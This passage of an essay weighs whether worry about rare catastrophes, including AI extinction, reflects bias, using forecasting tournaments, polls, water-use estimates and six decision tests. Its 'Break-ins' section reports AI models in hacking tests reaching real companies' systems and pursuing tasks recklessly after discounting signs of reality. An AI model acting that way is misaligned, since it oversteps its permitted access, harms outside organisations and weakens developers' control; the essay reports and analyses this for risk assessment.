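The Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit, ran a tournament in 2022 that compared specialists with "superforecasters", generalists who had done unusually well in earlier forecasting contests. The 169 participants spent months forecasting, arguing in teams and revising. At the end, the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%. Specialists in AI gave 3%. (Saeri and colleagues cite the tournament's figure as roughly 3%, which leaves out the superforecasters.)

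Critics of the worry have a good argument. The forecasters with the best records gave extinction one-eighth the probability that the specialists did, even after hearing the specialists' case.

In 2025 the institute checked the forecasts that had come due. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the specialists. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists had given 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached it in July 2025. Across four measures of AI progress, the superforecasters had assigned an average probability of about 10% to the actual outcomes, and the specialists about 25%. But across all the questions, which also covered subjects such as climate, the two groups were about equally accurate. People who had done better on the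 short-run questions did not give noticeably higher or lower estimates of the long-run dangers.

This should lower anyone's confidence in the 0.38%, but by less than it may seem. All four measures rose with the same wave of progress, so underestimating them is closer to one mistake than to four. An estimate of extinction risk also has at least two parts, how likely very powerful AI is and how likely it is to kill everyone if it arrives. Suppose a forecaster reached 0.4% by giving 40% to the first and 1% to the second. If she finds that she underrated progress, she can raise the 40% to at most 100%, so her estimate can't exceed 1% unless she also raises the second part. She might, because fast progress leaves less time to make the systems safe, but how well someone predicts test scores is only weak evidence about the second part.

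Weather forecasters learn each day whether it rained, but nobody has ever found out whether anyone's extinction forecasts were any good. People who have forecast elections accurately may be no better than others at forecasting extinction.

The institute also tested whether more argument would narrow the disagreement. In 2023 it brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who weren't, most of them very well informed, for eight weeks of discussion. The worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. By the end, each side had presumably heard which biases the other blamed for its view. If a bias explains either group's estimate, eight weeks of discussion with capable opponents did not remove it.

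None of these figures supports certainty. Huang's "0% chance" was about 2030, for which the estimates are far lower than for 2100. Saeri and colleagues report that forecasters in tournaments put the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of 800 million deaths by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%, which is close to zero at the low end but still above it.

### Break-ins

In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all disclosed that their AI models had got into other organisations' computer systems. The Indian Express reported on Google's intrusions in September, in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*. Several of the intrusions happened while the companies were testing how well their models could hack. In a September assessment of four of its own cases, Anthropic said it had told the models they were in a simulation but had mistakenly connected them to the real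 internet. It judged that the models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to hide what they had done.

A critic can fairly say that these stories will inflate fear, because people will remember an AI that escaped a test and hacked a company better than the tasks that went as planned. A list of incidents also doesn't show how often they happen unless it includes the number of tasks. The number of incidents found depends on how hard companies look, and after the first disclosures they had good reason to look harder. The models also seem to have been doing their assigned exercise in the wrong place, which is quite different from wanting to take over.

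The incidents are also evidence that developers may not keep their systems within set limits, so anyone who expected them to has reason to be less confident. Pinker was counting on developers to test a powerful machine before trusting it, but here the tests went wrong, at several of the richest and most experienced companies in the field.

A rough calculation shows how much she has learned. Carlsmith gave a 40% probability to the third step in his argument, that reliable systems are much harder to build than ones that only seem good enough. Suppose, for illustration, that break-ins like these are twice as likely if that step is true as if it is false. Its odds then rise from 2:3 to 4:3, a probability of 57%, and the product of all six steps rises from about 5% to about 7%. Even if the incidents proved the third step, the product would be only 13%, unless they also changed the probabilities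 of the other steps.

On these assumptions, raising an estimate from 5% to 7% is a sensible reaction to the news, while raising it from 5% to 90% is an overreaction. Someone whose estimate did not change at all needs a good reason, such as having expected incidents like these all along. Each further disclosure should also count for less than the one before, since the companies build similar models and test them in similar ways.

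Public concern about AI did not jump overall. In YouGov's polls, the share saying that AI was advancing too quickly was 71% in early May, before the disclosures, 65% around 1 June and 71% in October. The share who told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives was 55% in March and 53% in September. Pew Research Center (2026) found 52% more concerned than excited in June, compared with 50% a year earlier. Some other measures did rise, as YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports.

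The biggest change was in the gap between the parties. Between June and October, the share of Democrats who told YouGov that AI was advancing too quickly rose from 71% to 82%, while the share of Republicans fell from 66% to 59%. The October poll covered only registered voters, so the two polls are not quite comparable. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals with that worry has risen from 42% to 61% since 2023, while the share of conservatives has barely changed, from 45% to 44%.

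Politics explains this better than vividness does, because a memorable break-in should be memorable to everyone. Over those months President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown and Democrats attacked him for it. Many people, calm Republicans as much as alarmed Democrats, probably took their cue from their own side, which is closer to Kuran and Sunstein's cascades than to the availability heuristic.

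### A bottle of water per email

On one common worry about AI, the evidence supports the critics. Many people believe that asking a chatbot a question wastes a lot of water, which data centres use for cooling. In 2024 the *Washington Post*, working with the engineer Shaolei Ren, estimated that GPT-4 used 519 millilitres of water to write a 100-word email, slightly more than a standard bottle.

Estimates published in 2025 are far lower. Google measured its own systems and found that the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant uses 0.26 millilitres of water, about five drops. Altman put the average ChatGPT query at about 0.32 millilitres, without explaining how OpenAI had worked it out. The French company Mistral, which counted more of the supply chain, estimated 45 millilitres for an answer of about a page.

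The estimates vary widely partly because the companies counted different things. Google left out the water that power stations use to generate the electricity, which the *Post* had included, and a median doesn't show how much water the longest and most demanding requests use. But the conclusion doesn't depend on which figure is right. An American uses about 310 litres of water a day at home. A hundred prompts a day would add 26 millilitres by Google's figure and 4.5 litres by Mistral's, less than one flush of a toilet.

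So a person who gives up chatbots to save water is worrying about the wrong thing, but she isn't necessarily biased. If she believed the *Post*'s estimate, by which a hundred emails a day would use 52 litres of water, her concern was reasonable on the figures she had. A newer estimate would help her more than an explanation of availability bias.

A data centre can use a large share of a town's water, even though answering ChatGPT prompts uses very little of a country's. By Altman's figure, the 2.5 billion prompts that ChatGPT received each day in mid-2025 used about as much water as 2,600 Americans use at home. But data centres do much more than answer short questions, and each draws its water from one place. In The Dalles, a small city in Oregon, Google's data centres used more than a quarter of the city's water in 2021.

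In YouGov's poll at the start of June, 60% of Americans opposed having a data centre built in their community. Some were probably thinking of water, others of noise or electricity bills. If a resident of a dry county is worried about water, a critic who tells her that a prompt uses five drops of water is right, but that doesn't address her objection, which depends on how much water the site will use in a dry summer and how much the town can spare.

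## How to tell bias from attention to rare, very large harms

Some of the worried people in these six disputes were biased, some were paying sensible attention to an unlikely disaster, and many were probably both. Six questions help to tell the difference, and most apply to the reassurances as much as to the worries.

### 1. Does the critic have an independent estimate, and how uncertain is it?

A critic who has estimated the risk, and not just diagnosed bias, also needs to know how far off the estimate could be. Suppose a worried woman puts the yearly chance of an accident at 1 in 10,000, and the critic's best estimate is 1 in a million. If he can defend a range from 1 in 3 million to 1 in 300,000, her figure is too high. If the evidence allows a range from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 5,000, her figure lies inside it, and he can't call it a mistake. The error bounds in the *Reactor Safety Study*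 were too narrow, so anyone who used it in 1976 to prove a neighbour wrong claimed more than it could support.

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dark Speculation* that nobody can yet list the possible AI disasters, let alone give their probabilities. By contrast, when a new drug might damage the liver, doctors know what liver damage looks like and only have to find out how often it happens. Carpenter and colleagues propose that one group write detailed disaster scenarios and that insurance underwriters separately estimate how likely and how costly each would be. An American terrorism insurance programme set a precedent when it asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imagined car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta. The scenario specified the street corner and the wind direction. Underwriters with no past claims to go on are still guessing, but other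 people can check their written estimates.

A worried person may have no good estimate either, and some critics conclude that governments should leave the risk alone. The law professor Matthew Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, replied that regulators have long acted on risks they could only roughly estimate, including climate change and pandemics. He overstated his evidence when he wrote that most AI experts put the chance of extinction or something equivalent at 10% or more. In the largest survey, from 2023, between 38% and 51% gave a chance that high, depending on the wording. The median estimate was 5%, and his argument works just as well with that figure.

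### 2. Would the worry shrink if the odds fell a hundredfold?

A direct test for probability neglect is to ask the worried person how much she would want done if she came to believe the risk was a hundred times smaller. Her fear need not fall a hundredfold, but she should want less done.

Some people fail this test because their caution does not decrease when the risk or the possible harm is smaller. Many opponents of genetically modified food told researchers that they would prohibit it however small the risk, though they may have been stating a moral rule. The doctors who withheld morphine from dying patients were as cautious about addiction as they were with other patients, even though addiction hardly mattered for the dying.

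The question can mislead if she doesn't believe the new figure, because her estimate, and so her worry, will stay the same. It can also mislead when a precaution is very cheap. Someone who would keep a smoke alarm even if the house were a hundred times less likely to burn isn't neglecting probability.

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, argue that the research behind the idea that people overreact to small probabilities leaves out the consequences, and that a strong reaction to a small probability can be rational when the harm is very large. This objection fails against the shock experiment, where the harm was small and known, but it holds against a critic who applies that result to a pandemic.

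It is also fair to ask a calm person whether he would start to worry if the chance of harm rose a hundredfold. A superforecaster who put the chance of extinction by AI at 0.38% would then put it at 38%, and would presumably be alarmed.

### 3. Is the precaution worth its cost?

A precaution is worth taking when

p × r × L > C

where p is the probability of the harm, r is the share of the risk that the precaution removes, L is the loss if the harm happens, and C is the cost of the precaution, including any benefits people give up. The left-hand side is the expected loss that the precaution prevents.

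The two neighbours below the dam both put the chance of failure at 1 in 10,000 a year, but he expects 100 deaths if it fails and she expects 20,000. Suppose that strengthening the dam would halve the risk and cost $4 million a year, and that the town values preventing a death at the regulators' figure of $10 million.

- On her figures, the work prevents 0.0001 × 0.5 × $200 billion = $10 million of expected loss a year, so the town should do it.
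- On his figures, it prevents 0.0001 × 0.5 × $1 billion = $50,000, so the town should not.

Rearranging the formula shows that the work pays for itself when the probability is above C ÷ (r × L). This threshold is 1 in 25,000 with her figures and 1 in 125 with his.

Suppose a critic shows that a disaster film has inflated her estimate tenfold, and that the real chance is 1 in 100,000. The work would then prevent only $1 million of expected loss a year, so she should drop the idea. But if the work cost $500,000 a year, she should still want the dam strengthened, even though the critic is right about the probability. Correcting an exaggerated probability changes the decision only if the corrected figure is below the break-even point.

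The break-even probability falls as the loss grows, so the worse a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. The philosopher Huw Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, wants this principle to be as well known as "correlation is not causation". His main historical example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke up after launch in 1986, killing its crew of seven. NASA's managers told investigators that they aimed for a risk of 1 in 100,000 per flight, while the physicist Richard Feynman found engineers who put it at about 1 in 100. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights. The chance of losing two or more was about one in a million at the managers' figure and 39% at the engineers' figure.

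Price criticised a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that dismissed talk of extinction by AI as fearmongering. He argues that the bar for setting such a concern aside is extremely high, and that the editors could not have had the expertise to meet it. He suggests the record of commercial aviation, about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a very crude limit on the risk people should accept from AI that could kill everyone. Nobody could show that any new technology was that safe, as the self-driving mileage calculations make clear, so making his limit a condition for going ahead would stop almost everything. His principle is more useful for deciding which risks to investigate, because investigating usually takes few resources.

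The formula also explains why people who agree about the odds of an AI disaster can disagree about what to do. The superforecasters' estimate of a 0.38% chance of extinction by 2100 means about 30 million expected deaths in a world of 8 billion people. Removing one hundredth of that risk would prevent about 300,000 of them, a benefit worth $3 trillion at the American value of a life and $300 billion at a tenth of that value. So someone who accepts that low estimate can still consistently favour expensive precautions.

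But nobody has measured r for any AI policy. Auditors might catch a dangerous system or miss it. A slowdown by careful companies might hand the lead to careless ones, which would make r negative. A critic who doubts that a slowdown would work therefore has a serious objection. C could also be enormous if faster progress would have cured diseases.

### 4. Could the reassuring analysis be wrong?

When an expert says that a catastrophe has a one in a billion chance of happening, she is giving its probability if her argument is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, set out how to allow for the chance that it isn't. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

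P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

P(X|A) is the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound, which is the figure in the expert's report. P(X|not A) is its probability if the argument is flawed.

Suppose that the report's figure is one in a billion, that there is a one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw in the argument, and that if there is one, the risk is one in a thousand. Then

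P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

The risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the chance of a flaw, so a more precise calculation that lowered the report's figure to one in a trillion would leave the risk almost unchanged.

Ord and colleagues think that one in a thousand may be optimistic. They cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all papers got the scrutiny that those in leading journals get, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Most of this evidence comes from medicine. Physicists may make fewer mistakes, but they still make some. In 1954 the designers of an American hydrogen bomb expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium. The fallout irradiated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat,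 and one of them died.

Their main example is the fear that a particle accelerator might destroy the Earth, for instance by making a "strangelet", a clump of exotic matter that converts ordinary matter into more of itself. One influential analysis of an accelerator on Long Island, New York, put the risk below 2 in a billion per year. The analysis had about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake at each step adds up to a 0.3% chance of a mistake somewhere. After the accelerator had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a flaw. Earlier analyses had treated the Earth's survival so far as evidence of safety, but if the Earth had been destroyed, nobody would be alive to observe it. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and found that the risk was below one in a trillion per year. Finding a flaw in a safety argument is therefore a reason to check again,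 but it doesn't show that there is danger.

The smaller a risk estimate is, the less informative it is, because the risk from an error in the reasoning can far exceed the estimate itself. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, in a talk, put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider below 10⁻⁴⁰. If there were a one in a million chance that the reasoning was wrong, and a one in a million risk of disaster if it was, the total risk would be about one in a trillion, which is 10²⁸ times as large as 10⁻⁴⁰. General Electric's very low estimate of the chance that a reactor would fail to shut down had the same weakness.

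A second, independent argument lowers the total risk much more than a smaller risk estimate from the first argument would. If two arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and the total risk in the example falls back to about 2 in a billion. Mangano and his colleague Steven Giddings had used two arguments in their written analysis of the collider. They first gave reasons to think that tiny black holes would evaporate at once. They then argued that if the black holes did not evaporate, and could grow fast enough to matter, cosmic rays would already have created similar ones and destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

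Critics say that this reasoning would forbid dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that a dropped pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues answer that nobody knows of any way dropping a pencil could end the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel out.

The formula also applies to alarming arguments. Suppose someone's argument makes her 99% sure that AI will kill everyone. If she admits a one in five chance that the argument is flawed, and would put the risk at 5% in that case, her overall estimate should be 80%. The correction is small for estimates in the middle of the range. A one in a thousand chance of a flaw hardly changes an estimate of 10%.

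### 5. Can the harm spread, or end everything?

Men's heights cluster around an average, and no man is twice that height. But one person can own more than billions of others put together. Statisticians say that wealth has a fat tail, meaning that extreme cases are common and large enough to dominate the total. Pandemics have fat tails too. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, illustrates the difference with American share prices, which rose by 50% in their best month between 1871 and 2021. If monthly changes had followed a bell curve, as heights do, the largest rise would have been about 16%.

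A critic who argues from the record therefore has to consider the kind of harm. Twenty years with few deaths are good evidence about the risk from car crashes, because no single crash can kill a million people, but poor evidence about the risk from pandemics, because one bad year can kill more people than all the others combined.

Taleb and colleagues are most concerned with what they call ruin, a loss from which nobody recovers. If people take a 1 in 10,000 risk of ruin 10,000 times, the chance of ruin is 63%, and after 50,000 times it is more than 99%. They conclude from this that people must treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable. They also count a harm that lasts forever as infinite, so any probability of it above zero outweighs any benefit.

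The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. A 1 in a billion risk that people take once remains 1 in a billion. If extinction counts as infinitely bad, then a 1 in 100 chance of it is no worse than a 1 in a trillion chance, so the rule requires probability neglect. Sunstein's objection to strong precautionary rules also applies. A technology that people forgo might have stopped an asteroid or a plague that would cause extinction, so using it and forgoing it both have an infinite expected loss.

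The useful part of their argument is the distinction between harms that stay where they start and harms that spread. They put small amounts of nuclear power in the first group, which fits the record, since the worst accidents ruined regions, not continents. They put modified crops in the second, because the plants can cross with wild relatives. They argue that traditional breeding is safer because it is slow enough for bad variants to die out locally, but the American maize blight of 1970 counts against that.

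The economist Martin Weitzman reached a similar conclusion about climate change with more careful mathematics. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009), he supposes that scientists know the general shape of the range of possible outcomes but have to estimate its width from limited data. The width may be greater than they think, and allowing for that fattens the tail. As disasters get larger, their probability then falls only as a power of their size, while in the standard economic model the harm grows exponentially. For example, if the probability of a disaster of size s is 1/s¹⁰ and the harm is eˢ, their product is about 0.000002 at size 10 and about 53,000 at size 50, and it keeps growing. The total over all possible disasters is therefore infinite, so there is no limit to what people should give up now to have a little more in the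 worst futures. Weitzman called this the dismal theorem.

For illustration, Weitzman assumed a 5% chance that doubling greenhouse gases would eventually warm the world by more than 10°C, though he called such numbers "wildly uncertain". The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has since put the likely effect of doubling carbon dioxide at 2 to 5°C, with 90% confidence. Extreme warming therefore looks less likely, but Weitzman's figure also allowed for gases escaping from thawing soil.

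The climate economist William Nordhaus replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which many uncertain situations don't meet. In a 2010 draft, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, he explained that the infinity appears only if the tail is fat enough and people count falling to zero consumption as infinitely bad. Such people would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if its chance of hitting the Earth were 1 in 10 to the power of a million, and no real society would. He also examined past collapses in consumption and found that their tail was not fat enough. Finally, he noted that the theorem doesn't include policies. If nothing can prevent the very worst outcomes, they shouldn't affect the choice among policies, which is the same as saying that r is zero.

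Weitzman had expected some of this. He wrote in his original article that capping the loss removes the infinity, but that the answer then depends heavily on the size of the cap. He also answered Nordhaus directly in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009). Nordhaus agreed that tail events are sometimes extremely important.

Nordhaus's draft contains a check that doesn't depend on who is right about infinity. Planners deciding how far from a fault line to allow houses might first consider only earthquakes that strike once a century, then include those that strike once in 1,000 years, then once in 10,000. If the safe distance soon stops changing, they can ignore rarer earthquakes. If it keeps growing, an analysis of typical earthquakes leaves out ones that matter to the decision. For Waymo's cars, the answer should settle quickly, because even a very bad crash kills few people. For AI,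 including extinction can change the answer completely, so a critic who considers only everyday harms hasn't answered someone worried about extinction.

### 6. Does the reassuring side face the same scrutiny?

Price warns that people who stand to lose from a warning tend to attack whoever gives it. The day before *Challenger* flew, engineers at Thiokol, which made its booster rockets, argued for hours that the cold could make the seals fail. A NASA official said he was "appalled" by their advice, and Thiokol's managers then overruled the engineers and approved the launch. Ord and colleagues add that anyone who builds a model with a desired answer in mind is likely to find it, whether that answer is safety or danger. They suggest that one team of experts assess a risk while another tries to show that it is real, with repeated rounds of criticism.

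An interest can raise the chance that the argument behind an estimate is flawed, and the formula from the fourth test shows how much that matters. Suppose that in 1997 a doctor heard from Purdue that fewer than 1% of patients became addicted to the pills it sold. If she thought there was a 50% chance that the claim didn't apply to her patients, and would have guessed 10% in that case, her estimate should have been 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 10% = 5.5%. Purdue's interest in selling the pills was enough reason to make this adjustment, even if nobody had lied.

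Campaigners deserve the same scrutiny, as Séralini's rat study shows, but the burden of proof still depends on which mistake would be worse. Price points out that courts demand more from the prosecution because convicting an innocent person is so bad, while emergency rooms accept many false alarms because missing a heart attack is worse. Someone who says that people can safely ignore a possible catastrophe therefore has more to prove than someone who asks for an investigation. The difference shrinks when the precaution can itself kill, as the evacuation of Fukushima did.

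### What the tests can't settle

Multiplying small probabilities by huge losses can lead to absurd conclusions. In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, a stranger demands $10 and threatens to use secret powers to kill a trillion people if the victim refuses. If the victim gives the threat a one in a billion chance of being true, the expected loss is 1,000 lives, so minimizing expected loss means paying. If he hesitates, the stranger can raise the expected loss by threatening more people.

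Phillips-Robins suggests one solution, which is to give a claim a lower probability as its claimed stakes rise, because extravagant claims are usually false. The probability may fall faster than the stakes rise. Price replies that the problem doesn't arise for AI, because the probabilities people give to disaster are far from tiny. That is true of the published estimates. But anyone can make a far-fetched claim look serious by giving it "only" a 1% chance, so the 1% needs evidence too.

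Another response is to treat very small probabilities as zero. The philosopher Bradley Monton defended this in 2019 and called it Nicolausian discounting, after Nicolaus Bernoulli, who proposed it in 1714. It fits how people live, since nobody plans for every conceivable accident. The hard part is deciding which probabilities are small enough to ignore. In the eighteenth century, the French naturalist Buffon set the threshold at 1 in 10,000, because a man of 56 ignores his chance of dying within a day, which is about the same. Monton set his far lower, at about 1 in 2 quadrillion.

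The result also depends on how people divide up a risk. Under Buffon's line, a 1 in 20,000 chance of a meltdown per reactor per year counts as zero. But 100 reactors running for 40 years at that rate have an 18% chance of at least one meltdown, which is far above the line.

Phillips-Robins describes a further problem. Most people would give up a certainty of saving one life for a 99.999% chance of saving a million. They would presumably then accept a slightly smaller chance of saving vastly more, and so on. After about two million such steps, the chance of saving anyone is one in a billion. Anyone who rejects that final gamble has to say which step was the mistake, but no step looks much worse than the one before.

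Precaution can also cause harm. Phillips-Robins imagines a heart drug that would save thousands of lives, with a 0.001% chance that the trials have missed a serious long-term danger. If that danger would harm 3 million people, the expected number harmed is 30. A regulator who considered only the worst case would reject the drug and let thousands die. In the real cases, excessive caution probably left some Filipino children without vitamin A and some patients in pain.

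### When nobody has a probability

In 1921, the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, which people can measure, from uncertainty, which they can't. Knightian uncertainty now usually means that people know the possible outcomes but can't assign them probabilities.

Sunstein, who named probability neglect, had conceded that people might do well to focus on the worst case when the odds are unknown. In his 2007 book *Worst-Case Scenarios* he defended a precautionary principle limited to catastrophes. He has since considered when regulators facing Knightian uncertainty, where probabilities can't be assigned, should follow the maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. He takes an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner in which one option brings either $100 or a bullet, the other brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist, and nobody knows the odds.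 Choosing the second option seems sensible.

Sunstein doesn't think regulators should always choose this way. A country facing a thousand possible catastrophes of unknown probability could spend everything it had on the first few and have nothing left for dangers it knew to be likely. He thinks the rule makes most sense when one worst case is much worse than the other, the possible gains are similar, and precaution doesn't cost too much. Where those conditions don't quite hold, he still considers strong protective measures reasonable against a genuine catastrophe of unknown probability if waiting to learn more would be imprudent. AI is one of his examples. He says earlier writers applied the rule to nuclear power and genetically modified crops, and that those examples now look badly out of date.

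Phillips-Robins rejects the idea of unmeasurable uncertainty for policymakers, arguing that someone at a kerb has to cross or wait, and either choice implies a rough view of the odds. Sunstein answers that an observer could also infer probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make, but this doesn't mean the dogs know the odds. The disagreement often makes no practical difference, because a regulator needs to know only whether the probability is above the break-even point. If a precaution is justified at a 1% risk, she can take it even if she can't say whether the risk is 1% or 5%.

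### The six cases

The table scores each case on the six tests. In the odds column, "Unclear" means nobody seems to have asked worried people the question in a usable form.

| Case | 1. Independent estimate? | 2. Did worry follow the odds? | 3. Was precaution worth it? | 4. Could the reassurance be wrong? | 5. Can the harm spread or end everything? | 6. Did the reassuring side face scrutiny? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
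| Nuclear power | From 1975, with too narrow a range | Unclear | Safer reactors yes, closing them before coal plants no | Yes, and it was | Across a region | Too little before 1975 |
| Genetically modified food | Yes, on eating it | Often not | Allergy tests yes, blocking Golden Rice probably not | Yes, about small effects | Through fields, not through meals | Yes, from public bodies |
| Prescription opioids | No | Not for dying patients | For chronic pain yes, for the dying no | Yes, and it was | Through communities | Too little, too late |
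| COVID-19, February 2020 | No | Unclear | Yes, for early preparation | Yes, and it was | Worldwide | Little |
| Self-driving cars | None in 2017, good for Waymo now | Unclear | Freeway ban probably, city ban no | Yes, about deaths and other companies | Within one company's fleet | Partly, from insurers |
| Artificial intelligence | No, only forecasts | Unclear | Testing probably, slowdown unclear | Yes | Possibly to everyone | Partly |
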